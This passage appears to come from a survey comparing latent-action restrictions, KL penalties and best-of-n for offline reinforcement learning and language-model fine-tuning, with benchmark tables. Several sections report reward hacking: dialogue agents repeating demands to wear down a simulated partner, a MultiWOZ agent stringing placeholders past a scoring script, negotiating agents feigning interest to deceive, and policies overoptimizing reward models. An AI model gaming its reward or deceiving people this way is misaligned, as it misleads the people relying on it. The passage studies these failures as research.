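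PLAS did best on mixtures of this kind. In D4RL, a benchmark of simulated control tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table compares PLAS with BRAC, which penalises divergence, and with BEAR, which limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of samples differ.

| Recordings | PLAS | BRAC | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, mediocre and expert | 90 | 82 | 40 |
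| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 97 | 42 | 53 |
| Walker2D, mediocre only | 45 | 81 | 59 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre only | 39 | 46 | 42 |

Trained only on mediocre recordings, PLAS came last on both tasks. Being free to choose any action within the data helps a policy little when it has to do better than all of that data.

Zhou and colleagues also checked the critics on the mixed Walker2D data by comparing their estimates with the rewards the policies actually obtained. BEAR's critic greatly overestimated the rewards, BRAC's greatly underestimated them, and PLAS's had no large error in either direction. BRAC still outscored BEAR, which fits the common view that overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

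PLAS also has an optional network that loosens the restriction by adding a correction of at most ε to each number in the decoded action, where raw actions run from −1 to 1. With mediocre Walker2D data, the score rose from 45 without corrections to 67 at ε = 0.1, then fell to 39 at ε = 0.5. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, it rose from 33 to 36 at ε = 0.05 and fell to 2 at ε = 0.5. Small corrections outside the data recovered some of the lost performance, but large ones probably led to actions whose values the critic estimated poorly. Corrections of any size rarely improved scores on mixed data.

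What the decoder learns matters as much as the restriction. PLAS trains its decoder on all recorded actions equally, including useless ones. *Latent-Variable Advantage-Weighted Policy Optimization for Offline RL* (Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues, 2022) instead gave more weight to actions the critic rated above average. On 12 datasets that mixed different tasks or different ways of doing them, this method averaged 91 and PLAS averaged 20. Both methods kept codes within fixed bounds, so most of the gap probably comes from the decoder.

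### A small KL divergence with a large error

PLAS initially outperformed penalised methods, but *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021), which improved the KL penalty, later scored higher. It averaged 55.6 over 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 46.3 for PLAS, or 49.8 with its optional corrections, and about 31 for the original BRAC. This ranking is only rough, because the scores come from separate papers and both PLAS and BRAC+ had some settings tuned to the dataset.

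Some of the improvement came from penalising KL divergence rather than MMD. When the recorded actions form two clusters, as in ASPiRe's obstacle example, a bell-shaped policy centred between them can have a small MMD from the data even though almost no recorded actions lie near its centre. The KL penalty strongly discourages such a policy. On mixed Walker2D and HalfCheetah data, the version of BRAC+ with MMD did no better than imitation.

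The direction of the KL divergence matters too. The usual KL penalty discourages actions that are absent from the data. Some offline methods swap the two distributions, which penalises a policy for missing good recorded actions. Chen and colleagues showed that a policy with a bell-shaped action distribution, trained in this way, spread its actions across both routes around an obstacle, and most of them led to a collision.

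Even the better KL penalty did not stop the critic's estimates from inflating. The KL divergence does not measure how wrong the critic is about the actions that gained probability. A policy that raises a rare action's probability from 0.1% to 2% diverges by only 0.04 nats. If the critic overrates that action by 1,000, the policy's estimated value rises by 19. This weakness resembles the one that Kwa and colleagues found with heavy-tailed reward errors, but here the critic keeps learning from its own estimates, so the error can grow.

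Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna prove that the estimated value of the policy can rise in every round of training despite a KL limit. They assume that some change to the policy can always raise the critic's estimate, and that each round raises the estimates for recorded actions by more than √(KL/2) times the largest change in the estimates anywhere. The second assumption can hold in states with little data, where the critic's estimates are so steep that even a small update changes them a lot.

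Their remedy penalises steep changes in the critic's estimate around the policy's actions, and the penalty grows as the policy diverges from the data. Without it, the critic's estimates diverged on three of the six datasets they examined, and performance usually began to fall partway through training. In a test with the MMD version on Hopper, however, the remedy lowered the score, apparently because it also suppressed correct estimates for unrecorded actions.

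### Codes without a limit

In a latent space, the same search for high estimates can drive a policy towards codes the decoder was never trained on. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (Im, Kolobov and colleagues, 2026) shows how completely this can undo the restriction. Like DSRL, its method, LPS, steers a robot policy by choosing its starting noise. DSRL learns a second critic to score the noise, whereas LPS uses a decoder that turns noise into an action in a single step, so training can follow the ordinary critic's gradient back through the decoder to the noise. Im and colleagues argue that a second critic can have roughly the right values but the wrong gradients, and so steer the policy in the wrong direction.

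When the noise could take any value, its length kept growing during training. To prevent this, Im and colleagues put all codes on a sphere by rescaling each one to length √d, both when training the decoder and when steering it. They chose this length because a list of d random Gaussian numbers nearly always has a length close to √d if d is large.

They tested the change on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, each averaged over five versions of the task. The penalised method also uses codes from a sphere.

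| Task | Penalised method | DSRL, sphere | LPS, Gaussian codes | LPS, sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 97 | 97 | 0 | 99 |
| Two cubes | 36 | 56 | 0 | 64 |
| Scene | 87 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 39 | 100 | 14 | 100 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 22 | 27 | 3 | 27 |

DSRL also scored 0 on all five with Gaussian codes. These are the same methods with and without a limit on the codes, so the limit accounts for nearly all of the difference in their scores. Keeping each number in a code between −2 and 2 worked less well than the sphere, because the policy often pushed codes to the edge of that range, where training could barely adjust them.

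Tan and colleagues' humanoid nearly always fell when its codes came from a plain sphere, but its decoder had been trained on only a small part of the sphere's surface. Im and colleagues draw training codes evenly from the whole sphere, so their decoder is trained on every region the policy can reach.

Chen and colleagues likewise found that their method did much worse without its limit on codes, but a fall in success does not by itself show that the policy exploited the critic. Alles, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also recorded the critic's estimates. Their method, C-LAP, learns a simulator from the recordings and trains the policy inside it. Like the tennis robot's controller, it keeps each code within a set number of standard deviations of the average for the current state. When they removed this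 limit on four Walker2D datasets, the estimates rose far above the values in the data while the actual returns collapsed. With the limit, the returns were high and the estimates stayed realistic.

### Sensitivity to the penalty weight

The penalised method in Im and colleagues' comparison does not use KL divergence. For each random noise input, it compares the trained policy's action a with the reference policy's action a_ref, and maximises

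$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|a-a_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

The second expectation is an upper bound on the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The penalty is therefore small if every action moves slightly into a gap in the data, whereas the KL divergence could be enormous. Switching between two distant actions can incur a large penalty, even if both are common in the data.

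Im and colleagues varied the weight β from 0.01 to 300 on three tasks. On each task, success peaked at one value and fell quickly on either side. In the main experiments, the best weight for one version of the penalised method ranged from 0.1 to 30 across tasks. Researchers can search for such a value in simulation, but on a real robot every trial takes time and may damage something.

LPS and DSRL gave nearly constant success over the same range of weights. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because neither method has a weight that trades reward against closeness to the data, and β only multiplied the imitation loss that trains the decoder. Im and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser whose step sizes hardly depend on the scale of the loss, so changing β was unlikely to matter.

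The width of the limit on codes is a fairer counterpart to β. Alles and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 3 standard deviations and saw little change on three of four Walker2D datasets, but training collapsed at 10. For PLAS, a limit of 0.5 suited two datasets and a limit of 2 suited most others. A hard restriction also requires choosing a setting, but in these tests a wider range of values worked than for β.

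### Latent steering on a real robot

Im and colleagues then tested LPS on a real Franka arm. People remotely controlled the arm to record 50 successful demonstrations of each of four tasks. The table gives successes out of 20 trials for LPS, DSRL and two policies that only imitated the recordings.

| Task | Imitation, ten-step decoder | Imitation, one-step decoder | DSRL | LPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
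| Put an aubergine in a bin | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Pick and place carrots | 14 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| Plug in a light bulb | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Refill tape | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total out of 80 | 25 | 23 | 28 | 45 |

LPS nearly doubled the success rate of its own imitation policy without any practice on the robot. The demonstrators had sometimes paused or made jerky corrections, and the imitation policies copied these habits, so they dropped carrots too early or froze while lining up the bulb. LPS made these mistakes less often. An anchor learned from human demonstrations includes the demonstrators' hesitation, and here the critic helped the policy avoid it while keeping to recorded skills.

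DSRL succeeded three more times than imitation, a difference that could easily be chance. Its steering had worked much better in Wagenmaker and colleagues' experiments, where the robot could practise and correct its critics. Im and colleagues did not test a penalised policy on the robot, so the trials support latent steering over imitation but do not show how hard anchors compare with soft ones.

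### Forty tests of four kinds of anchor

The broadest direct comparison comes from October 2026. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, tested seven methods on 20 OGBench tasks, each with two datasets. In the tasks, a simulated ant crosses a maze or a robot arm manipulates one cube, two cubes or a scene of several objects. An expert policy produced the clean data and a very noisy policy the noisy data. All seven methods start by training a network to imitate the recordings, then use a critic to improve on it in different ways:

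- IFQL uses best-of-n, with 32 actions from the imitation policy and the critic's estimate as the score.
- QAM uses a KL penalty and trains the policy towards the exponentially reweighted reference, with the critic's estimate as the reward. QAM-E adds a small learned correction to each action.
- FQL uses the Wasserstein penalty described above.
- DSRL, ReFORM and LASER restrict the policy to a latent space. LASER also rewards it for varying its codes.

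The table gives mean success in percent. The last column leaves out the ant maze with noisy data, which has a large effect on the ranking.

| Method | Clean data | Noisy data | All 40 settings | Without the noisy maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASER | 84 | 82 | 83 | 82 |
| ReFORM | 77 | 66 | 72 | 69 |
| DSRL | 80 | 54 | 67 | 77 |
| QAM-E | 79 | 52 | 66 | 75 |
| QAM | 78 | 51 | 65 | 74 |
| FQL | 67 | 60 | 63 | 59 |
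| IFQL | 48 | 24 | 36 | 34 |

LASER came within 5% of the best mean success in 34 of the 40 settings. It used the same values for its two method-specific hyperparameters throughout, although action lengths and how pessimistic the critic was varied by environment for all methods. FQL came sixth even with tuning, and its penalty weight had to range from 0.3 to 300 across environments, while DSRL's limit on its noise ranged only from 0.5 to 1.5.

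The choice between a latent space and a KL penalty mattered much less than LASER's lead suggests. On clean data, DSRL, QAM and ReFORM were within about three points of each other. ReFORM beat QAM overall only because of the noisy maze, where ReFORM averaged 91% and QAM scored 0%. QAM did better in the other 35 settings.

Best-of-n (IFQL) did worst, perhaps partly because it caps the density ratio. With noisy one-cube data, it succeeded 19% of the time, while QAM and FQL both succeeded 100% of the time. If nearly all recorded actions are noisy, nearly all of the 32 candidates are too, and the critic can only choose the least bad. But IFQL also trains its critic differently, using only recorded actions, so the comparison does not isolate the anchor's effect. On five harder puzzle tasks with much more data, IFQL averaged 35%, far above QAM's 1% and FQL's 5% but well below LASER's 79%.

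### Caution and exploitation can give the same score

QAM and DSRL both scored zero on all five noisy-maze tasks, possibly because they were constrained too tightly. Zhang, So and colleagues argue that a KL penalty holds a policy back when the best actions are very rare in the data, as they may be in recordings from a noisy policy. FQL's results support this explanation, since it averaged 95% on the same tasks with its weakest penalty.

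DSRL is harder to explain in this way. Its latent space allows it to choose a rare action with any frequency, as long as the action is within its noise limit. It may have exploited an error in its critic, its limit may have excluded the necessary actions, or training may simply have failed. Success rates cannot distinguish these cases. An overly cautious policy and one that exploits its critic both earn little reward, but the critic should predict high reward only for the exploiting policy. Zhou et al. and Alles et al. compared predictions with actual returns, but the success tables for LASER and LPS do not include the predictions.

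Weakening the anchor helps a policy that is too cautious but harms one that exploits the critic. All seven methods scored zero on the fifth goal of the scene task with noisy data, and those scores don't show whether to weaken or strengthen any method's anchor.

### False maxima inside the data

The critic can be wrong even when the policy stays within the data. Zhang, So and colleagues show this in a small two-dimensional world, where an agent starts in one of two areas at the bottom and has to get past a wall to reach a target at the top. Its actions are velocities, and it stays where it is if a move would take it into an obstacle.

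A policy with almost no anchor failed because it chose velocities unlike any in the data, for which the critic's estimates were wrong. The researchers then confined the policy to a latent space and trained it only to maximise the critic's estimate. Every action it chose was of a kind found in the data, but starting from the left, it moved straight up and got stuck at the wall. It had correctly found the point where the critic's estimate was highest, but that estimate was wrong.

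The policy and critic had caused this error together. The critic's training target depends on the action the policy would take next, and the policy had become almost deterministic. In each state, the critic therefore kept evaluating nearly the same action and learned little about the alternatives. When the researchers added random noise to the actions in the critic's targets, the critic's estimates improved, but the policy still settled on a poor action.

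LASER instead gives the policy an entropy bonus, αH, for varying its codes:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,z)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),\qquad \pi^*(z\mid s)\propto e^{Q(s,z)/\alpha}$$

Q(s, z) is the critic's estimate for the action that code z produces, and the codes fill a ball of fixed radius. Suppose a false peak fills 0.1% of the ball and has an estimate of 5, a good region fills 20% and has an estimate of 4, and the rest has an estimate of 0. Without the entropy term, the policy always chooses the false peak. With α = 0.5, it chooses the peak about 4% of the time and the good region 96%. The entropy term also exposes the critic to a wider range of actions, which makes its estimates more accurate. In the two-dimensional world, the agent learned to go round the wall.

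The protection depends on the false peak being narrow and on α being large enough. At α = 0.1, the policy in the constructed case chooses the peak 99% of the time. In practice, LASER also has a best setting. On a two-cube task with clean data, its usual weight of 0.1 gave 89% success. Halving the weight gave 79% and doubling it gave 78%, while a weight of about 0.33 gave 50% and one of about 0.03 gave 30%. The same weight probably works across so many tasks partly because LASER first rescales the critic's slopes to a standard average size.

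### An entropy bonus as a KL penalty

LASER's entropy term, like SAC's, amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, here over the ball of codes. LASER also trains its decoder to turn uniformly distributed codes into the recorded actions. If the decoder did this perfectly and gave a different action for every code, the penalty on codes would equal a KL penalty on actions with the data as reference, because relabelling outcomes one for one doesn't change a KL divergence. LASER, the method at the top of the table, therefore combines a hard restriction with a soft penalty, as SPiRL does.

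Zhang, So and colleagues tested a version in which this equivalence does not hold. They trained the decoder on an uneven distribution of codes but still rewarded the policy for spreading its codes uniformly. The success rate on the one task they tried was about the same, which suggests that spreading the codes helps even when it does not keep the policy close to the code frequencies in the data.

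In an ablation on the 20 one-cube and two-cube settings, the latent policy with only the hard restriction and no entropy term averaged 58%, compared with 86% for LASER. QAM, which has a KL penalty but no latent restriction, averaged 81% on the same settings. Some of the 28-point gap between the two latent policies may come from the training method, because the version without entropy was trained by passing the critic's gradient back through a ten-step network, which made training less stable in another test. Still, these results don't support the idea that confining a policy to the data is enough.

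ReFORM, an earlier method from the same group, has no explicit entropy term but spreads its codes as a side effect of keeping them inside the ball. It builds each code in ten steps and cancels any movement out through the ball's surface. If a step points straight outwards, the code stays where it was, so codes do not all gather at one point. In the two-cube tasks, between 97% and 99% of the steps would have left the ball without this correction. ReFORM averaged 72% on the 20 cube settings but only 32% with noisy two-cube data, below the 43% of the version with no entropy term, suggesting that this side effect is a poor substitute for an adjustable entropy weight.

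Variety helps only if it stays within learned actions. In another test, Zhang, So and colleagues replaced a small share of the actions in QAM's reference data with random ones, so that the reference gave some probability to every possible action. Success on a two-cube task fell from 83% to 38% when 3% of the actions were random, and to 9% when 10% were. The KL penalty may have stopped discouraging actions that the critic misjudged, or the policy may have imitated the random movements.

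The same is true of a decoder. Zhang, So and colleagues acknowledge that LASER inherits any mistakes its decoder makes, and that recordings can include unsafe actions. Limiting the codes prevents neither problem. They suggest detecting when the imitation network produces unfamiliar actions, or training it with stricter limits, but have not yet tested either.

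## Dialogue agents: choosing latent actions instead of words

A frozen decoder can produce sentences as well as movements. The policy chooses a code for what to say, and the decoder turns that code into a sentence. Researchers adopted this design because reinforcement learning on individual words had raised dialogue agents' scores but made their language worse.

### Negotiating word by word

For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each person, but neither could see how the other valued them, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. A network trained to imitate these dialogues wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. The researchers then trained it further by reinforcement learning, treating each word as an action and the network's negotiating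 score as the reward. It negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation network, because the language had drifted away from English when both agents learned.

After every four reinforcement updates, the agent also received one ordinary update on the human dialogues as a soft anchor. Like the swapped KL divergence used in some offline robot learning, this anchor is barely sensitive to how strange the agent's new replies are. If an agent spends half its turns on a message that people send once in a million turns, and otherwise writes as people do, the usual KL divergence is 6.2 nats. The swapped one is only 0.69 nats, and would still be 0.69 if the message were a thousand times rarer.

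A third agent used a form of best-of-n instead of reinforcement learning. It drew ten candidate messages from the imitation network, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitation network | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
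|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Best-of-10 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Here the proxy reward is performance against the simulated partner, and the true objective is performance against people. Reinforcement learning and best-of-10 did about equally well against the simulated partner, but against people, only best-of-10 did better than imitation. The agents that pursued a high score tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The simulated partner often gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

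This is a rare direct comparison of a hard restriction with a soft anchor, and the hard restriction did better. But best-of-10 also planned ahead at every turn, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning did not, so the cap on the density ratio may not have caused the difference.

### One code for each reply

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) had dialogue agents choose codes instead of words. An encoder maps the conversation so far to a distribution over codes, and a decoder turns the sampled code into a complete reply. In the best version, each code consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, giving about 10 trillion possible codes.

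The encoder and decoder first learn together from human dialogues, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid c)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid c)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where c is the conversation, x the person's actual reply, z the code and p(z) a uniform distribution. The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reproduce the reply. The second, with β = 0.01, keeps the encoder from settling on a few codes too early. Without it, the negotiating agent's final reward was 4.23 instead of 7.27, because it explored too little.

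A more common training method uses another network to infer the code from the reply. The decoder then learns only from codes chosen with knowledge of the reply, but in a live conversation the code must be chosen before the reply exists. Zhao and colleagues found that this made the decoder much worse at predicting human replies when the codes came from the conversation alone. PULSE-style decoders have a similar weakness when a policy chooses codes unlike the encoder's.

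Reinforcement learning then updates only the encoder and leaves the decoder frozen. The agent makes one decision per reply instead of one per word, so it is easier to work out which decisions led to the reward. Because this method differs from word-level training in several ways at once, comparing the two does not isolate the effect of freezing the decoder.

### Results on DealOrNoDeal and MultiWOZ

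Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the negotiation dataset, DealOrNoDeal, and on MultiWOZ, a set of 10,438 conversations in which a user asks an assistant for information such as train times. In MultiWOZ, the agent writes each of the assistant's replies in a recorded conversation, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the agent writes. A script counts the conversation as a success if the agent has made a suitable recommendation and given all the information the user asked for.

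Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human replies. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. BLEU measures how many words and phrases the agent's replies share with the human ones.

| Agent | Negotiation reward | Perplexity | Distinct replies | MultiWOZ success | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
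| Words, imitation only | 3.75 | 5.23 | 109 | 61.0% | 3.98 | 18.9 |
| Words, reinforcement learning | 7.61 | 8.23 | 5 | 79.1% | 17.11 | 1.4 |
| Codes, imitation only | 2.65 | 5.35 | 58 | 57.4% | 4.05 | 19.1 |
| Codes, reinforcement learning | 7.27 | 6.14 | 202 | 79.2% | 5.22 | 12.8 |

Choosing codes instead of words reduced negotiation reward by 0.34 points but did not reduce MultiWOZ success, and it kept the language much closer to people's. The language still changed somewhat, since BLEU fell by a third in MultiWOZ.

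The word-level agents had found exploits in both tasks. In the negotiations, the agent had learned that the simulated partner would eventually yield if asked repeatedly for the hat and ball, so it used only five different replies across all test scenarios. In MultiWOZ, the agent strung together placeholders for train numbers, places and days, which the script accepted as information.

The word-level agents had no KL penalty. The negotiating agent used Lewis and colleagues' four-to-one schedule of supervised updates, and the MultiWOZ agent in the table had no anchor. Zhao and colleagues also trained a MultiWOZ agent with one supervised update for every hundred reinforcement updates. Its language was better, but it could not reach the same success rate. They plotted the best reward each agent reached within a given limit on perplexity, which is fairer than comparing final scores, and the agents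 that chose codes did much better on both datasets. These plots are good evidence against using supervised updates as a soft anchor, but weak evidence about a KL penalty, which would have discouraged strings of placeholders much more strongly.

The evidence that the latent agent avoided exploiting the simulated partner is also weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues point to its 202 different replies and its varied tactics, such as asking what the partner wants. But in both example dialogues they published, the agent wins by rewording its original demand. Lewis and colleagues had found that this tactic works better on a simulated partner than on people, and Zhao and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

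### CoLA: a code for each token

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions*, applied the idea to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Their system, CoLA, chooses one of only 64 codes for each token, instead of one code for each reply.

To learn the codes, one network reads the text so far together with the next token and picks a code. The language model, with a small added module, then predicts that token from the earlier text and the code. These two models train together, so the code comes to carry information about the next token that the earlier text lacks. A third network, the policy, then learns to predict the code from the earlier text alone.

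During reinforcement learning, only the policy changes. The frozen language model always produces the most likely token for the chosen code, so at each step the policy can reach at most 64 of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. This strictly limits the policy's support at each step but still allows an enormous number of longer texts.

Jia and colleagues compared CoLA with the original Llama, fine-tuned on the same task data and then trained by reinforcement learning on tokens. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, and ScienceWorld consists of simple science tasks. Tasks labelled "new" are unlike those in training.

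| Task | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, after reinforcement learning | CoLA, fine-tuned | CoLA, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 41.0 | 42.4 |
| ALFWorld | 68.6 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld, new | 67.9 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 74.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 17.0 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 17.5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.8 |

CoLA scored higher on every task, but most of its lead came from the fine-tuning. Averaged over the five rows, it was 5.1 points ahead before reinforcement learning and 6.6 points ahead afterwards. On MATH-500, reinforcement learning added less to CoLA's score than to Llama's. The rewards depend on correct answers and completed tasks, so they leave little room for exploitation.

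### CoLA with and without a KL penalty

In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues gave the policies a reward that they could exploit. They trained reward models to prefer answers in an academic, business, entertaining or literary style, then used the same reward models to train CoLA and Llama, each once with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 and once without. GPT-4 then judged the answers, providing a measure separate from the reward.

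Without the penalty, Llama won only 3.5% of comparisons with the penalised Llama. The version trained for academic style began its answers with a claim to be a researcher and a question about what the user meant, even when the user wanted a sentence translated. The version trained for literary style sometimes repeated the same two lines of verse until it reached the length limit. CoLA without the penalty won 52.7% of comparisons with the penalised CoLA, so removing the penalty did not clearly harm it.

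With neither system penalised, CoLA beat Llama 96.1% of the time. With both penalised, CoLA won 64.0% of the time on average across four styles. It won 84.1% and 73.9% in two of the styles and was about even in the other two, at 50.4% and 47.5%. The small penalty had therefore removed most of Llama's disadvantage, and Jia and colleagues tried no other value of β above zero. A better-chosen β might have removed the rest, or shown that the latent restriction provides a benefit that a penalty cannot.

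Even with the same β, the same change in text can incur a larger penalty in CoLA than in Llama, and never a smaller one, because CoLA's penalty applies to codes and Llama's to tokens. Two codes can produce the same token, so CoLA's codes may change without changing its text, and the divergence measured on codes is always at least as large as the divergence in the text they produce.

It is also unclear how strongly CoLA optimised the reward, because Jia and colleagues do not report the reward that each system reached or how far it moved from its reference. Several of CoLA's published answers in the academic style have no obvious academic tone and read like an ordinary assistant's. A policy that barely changes will seem to resist a bad reward, even though it would also learn little from a good one. Plotting GPT-4's judgement against the reward for several values of β would show whether CoLA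 resists exploitation or just changed little.

### Retained ability

Jia and colleagues also measured how much general ability the models kept, but did so after supervised fine-tuning on the four styles, before any reinforcement learning. The original Llama lost more than 13 points on average on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while CoLA lost about one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both models' scores changed by less than half a point.

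These figures suggest that supplying a code for each token makes fine-tuning less disruptive. They do not show the benefit of a frozen decoder, because this stage of training updates CoLA's language model too. Adding the codes also lowered performance on MathQA, another mathematics test. Before any fine-tuning, CoLA scored 34.2, compared with 39.7 for the original Llama, and it stayed behind after fine-tuning in all four styles.

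### Later work with images

In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) extended CoLA to models that discuss pictures. They used 128 codes and tested two models, of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on playing a character and tailoring answers to a particular user. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, choosing codes scored about 4% higher than choosing tokens. With GRPO, for example, the smaller model scored 0.893 with codes and 0.831 with tokens, where 1 would match the reference answers. Using 64 or 256 codes instead made almost no difference.

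The policy that chose codes had a KL penalty of 0.01, but the paper does not specify one for the token-level policies. The larger problem is that Qwen3-235B both supplied the training reward and judged the results, using the same instructions, so the reported score is the proxy reward itself. Li and colleagues note that earlier work found these judgements to correlate well with people's, but such a correlation can break down once a policy trains against the judge. The higher scores could reflect better conversation or more successful exploitation of the judge.

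*INTACT* (2026) combines the two kinds of anchor by feeding latent vectors to a frozen language model and using a KL term to keep its output close to that of the unsteered model. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have so far validated CoLA and its predecessor only at moderate scale.

### What a frozen decoder can still say

The decoder in Zhao and colleagues' system receives only the code, not the conversation. If a code means "deal", the decoder will produce an acceptance whatever the offer, just as SPiRL's maze decoder would drive an agent into a wall. The frozen decoder protects the wording of a reply, but only the policy determines whether the reply makes sense or is true.

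CoLA's language model sees the earlier text, but its codes can still steer it towards almost any ordinary text. Given the right codes, it assigned the actual next token in a set of test documents a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 17% for the original Llama. A policy that chooses the codes could therefore probably reproduce much of an ordinary text, including its falsehoods. In one published example, CoLA explains the British expression "knocking on" as trying hard, when it means getting old. The stock phrases that the unpenalised Llama came to repeat were also fluent English, so CoLA's decoder could probably have produced them if the policy had learned to choose the right codes.

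Deception doesn't need unusual language either. Lewis and colleagues found that their negotiating agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could later concede it. An honest negotiator with different values might have sent the same messages, so a decoder trained on honest negotiations would have learned all the sentences needed for this deception.

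## Best-of-n, filtering and KL-penalised training of language models

Language model developers rarely use latent codes. They usually draw several answers and keep the best one, or train the whole network with a KL penalty. Researchers have tested both methods on the same models with the same proxy rewards, which should allow a direct comparison between a hard restriction and a soft one. But most runs in the founding study had no KL penalty.

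### Reward models and gold models

To train a reward model, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give each answer a score r so that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

matches their choices. If A scores two points more than B, for example, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The network learns from a limited number of comparisons, so its scores are least reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared.

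Measuring how much a policy exploits those errors would take fresh human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the people with a larger reward model. This "gold" model labels pairs of answers, smaller proxy models learn from the labels, and the policy then optimises a proxy. The gold model's score stands in for the true objective, and researchers can compute it as often as they like.

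The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies between 3 million and 3 billion. In most experiments the policy was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations, and the proxies were trained on 90,000 comparisons. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of runs, so their main comparison is between best-of-n and reinforcement learning that starts from the reference policy but has no penalty for diverging from it.

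A gold model's scores can also be wrong. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Averages over many prompts are much smoother, but they still measure agreement with the gold model rather than with people. If the proxy and gold models make similar mistakes, these experiments understate how much the policy exploits the proxy.

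### Gold reward as a function of divergence

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward R follows a simple curve when they plot it against d, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is not the penalty weight. The first term is the gain from optimising the proxy, and the β term is the loss that builds up as the policy moves further from its starting point. The proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward peaks and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope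 would be infinite.

The formulas also imply that the gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning. If the gold reward under best-of-n peaked at n = 19, for instance, the whole gain would be lost by about n = 8,100.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline began later. Proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

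Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not cause the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the gold reward would rise by half as much as the proxy reward.

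### Why equal KL does not mean equal exploitation

Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to exploit the proxy. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning.

The KL divergence counts every change in behaviour, including changes that don't affect reward. Suppose that training makes a policy begin every answer with "Certainly", which the reference does 1% of the time. This adds 4.6 nats without changing the score that either reward model gives the answers. Best-of-270 has the same divergence, but all of it comes from selecting for proxy reward. A policy can also change its behaviour in one important respect with very little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different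 methods have optimised a reward.

The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher than that of best-of-n. The hard restriction in best-of-n thus gave no advantage in peak gold reward. It did make extreme optimisation computationally demanding, since best-of-n needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats, while a training run without a penalty can get that far by continuing.

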